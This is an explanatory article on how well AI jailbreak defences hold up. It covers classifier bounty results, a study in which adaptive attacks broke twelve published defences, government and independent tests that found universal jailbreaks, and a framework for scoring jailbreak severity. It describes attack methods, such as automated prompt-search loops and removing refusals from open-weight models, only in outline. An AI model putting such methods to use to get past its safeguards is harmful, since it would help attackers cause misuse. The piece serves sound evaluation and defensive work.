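The large drop in computation is hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because high-risk jailbreaks are so rare. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of producing one or none. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

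The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it looks in the paper's abstract. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak in the last two designs. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some in the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. They mention none for the final system, which had about 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

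Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues find this gap worrying because it suggests that someone could develop an attack that reduces the score less.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

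Anthropic's bounty participants knew how the system worked and could adjust their attacks to it. Most published defences have never been tested against attackers like these. Their developers usually test them on a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a joint study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Each automated attack runs in a loop that generates prompts, scores the results and uses the most promising prompts to write the next batch. In one version, reinforcement learning also updates the model that writes the prompts. More than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

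| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% and 95% |

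The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on a task the attacker had substituted for the user's, which was about as high as with no defence. Many of these defences had looked much stronger on fixed tests. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time with a standard set of prompt injections, compared with 96% when Nasr and colleagues adapted them. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and knowing its design raised this to the 95% in the table.

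These rates describe the worst case. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's computing power and provided the detectors' confidence scores, which an ordinary customer might not see. Many of the tests also concern prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Anthropic's classifiers were not among the 12 defenses tested, and most of the detectors were small models of an older type. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

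On a selected subset of the tests, the human participants succeeded every time and the automated search 69% of the time. This compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program, so it reveals little about how a single person would do. Still, a developer can't treat a failed automated search as proof of safety. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best fail to show that a defence is broken.

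### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models, often before release. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. If every defence eventually fails, the time it takes to break is a more useful measure than whether it breaks, and AISI has tracked this too.

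The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, with the time the institute's experts needed to break a model's safeguards rising from minutes to several hours. At that rate, an attack that once took ten minutes would now take nearly seven hours, which is an obstacle for a casual user but less than a day's work for an expert.

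The improvement also applies only to certain models and kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, a red-teamer says that the latest models from different providers may take about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. He adds that companies have concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, and that jailbreaks for other requests may still take about ten minutes. A model can therefore do well in its developer's tests for weapons questions and still produce offensive jokes that users post online.

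AISI's findings in 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. In February it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model will become a less reliable measure of how hard it is to break.

AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

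OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 more intensively than any earlier release. It spent over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one processor running for 80 years, on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. This account comes from OpenAI's system card as summarised in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent; AISI's blog has no separate post on these tests. The jailbreaks kept working during long agent tasks, and the model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill, so the attacks apparently avoided the loss of quality that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

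OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI had reported before it released the model. But each earlier round of testing had found more attacks, so another round might well have too.

A universal jailbreak announced on social media in July 2026 remains unverified. Checking it would require a set of forbidden requests chosen in advance, the model's complete answers, and a comparison with what the model can do without its safeguards, none of which a screenshot of one answer provides.

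### Large differences between developers

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, the test by Timm and colleagues, came out in July 2026. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak for it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how they used more than 60 publicly documented techniques to assemble 1,000 attacks at random and 500 with expert guidance, then ran them all against each of four models.

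| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

This is compatible with AISI's result because FAR.AI recombined published attacks, while AISI's experts developed theirs against the model itself, before OpenAI had fixed what they found. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, meaning that a model open to attacks that other companies already stop will fail, but one that passes may still be insecure.

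In December, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker of model safety. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given up to 15 tries at prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google did best, though its older Gemini 3.1 Pro had done badly against FAR.AI's jailbreaks. The newer model may explain the difference, but resistance to prompt injection doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

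Attackers can choose the weakest model that is good enough for their purpose. They can also download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The head of one security company told The New York Times that removing them was very complicated a year earlier, but that people could now do it from a phone.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to guard

A request for help with a nerve agent is suspicious whoever sends it, but attackers and defenders in cybersecurity often ask for the same thing. Anthropic therefore trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four groups of requests.

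| Group | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's network by breaking into it | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Analysing logs after an attack | Allow |

Whether a network test is legitimate or criminal depends on who runs it and with whose permission, and the text of a request can't prove either. Anthropic says it will block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. OpenAI likewise reserves the most sensitive abilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. Rephrasing a request can't get past a check on who is asking, but an attacker could still steal or borrow a trusted person's account.

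Closing a loophole can also block legitimate users. In April 2026 the security firm LayerX found a simple way to get Claude to attack a network, and the loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it. The New York Times noted that closing it might have stopped some hackers, but also companies testing their own defences.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

Universal jailbreaks still turn up, so developers have to decide which to fix first, and they often disagree with the people who find them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, set their own timetable for fixing them and don't guarantee to act at all. Anthropic's dispute with a hacker over Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly such a disagreement.

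Anthropic published a draft severity scale in early July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a shared framework for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. It gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

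- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- capability scope, or how many kinds of attack it helps with
- ease of deployment, or how easily someone who knows the method can use it
- ease of discovery, or how easily others can find it

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. It is 0 if the attacker could do as well with existing tools and 3 if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. Scope is 0 if the method works for one specific action or target and 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign.

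An attack success rate doesn't measure any of this directly. Suppose one prompt gets our reading assistant to name the murderer every time, but the novel is a classic whose ending is in every encyclopedia. The prompt has a 100% success rate and zero capability gain. Another prompt works only 2% of the time, but on a novel the publisher hasn't released yet, so it gives the reader something she couldn't get elsewhere. Reliability still matters. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if it produces so many wrong answers that only an expert could pick out the right ones.

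A jailbreak's severity also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw shortly before that would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Because the baseline includes other AI models, a weakly guarded model can lower the severity score of a jailbreak in a well-guarded one. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model for $58, they gain little by jailbreaking the better-protected one. The developer would then be right to use the score to decide what to fix first, but a run of low scores could mean that the available alternatives had become more dangerous.

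Scoring also requires judgment, and a developer that rates jailbreaks in its own model has an interest in low scores. Anthropic's draft partly guards against this by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it. The Forum is taking comments on its version until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.
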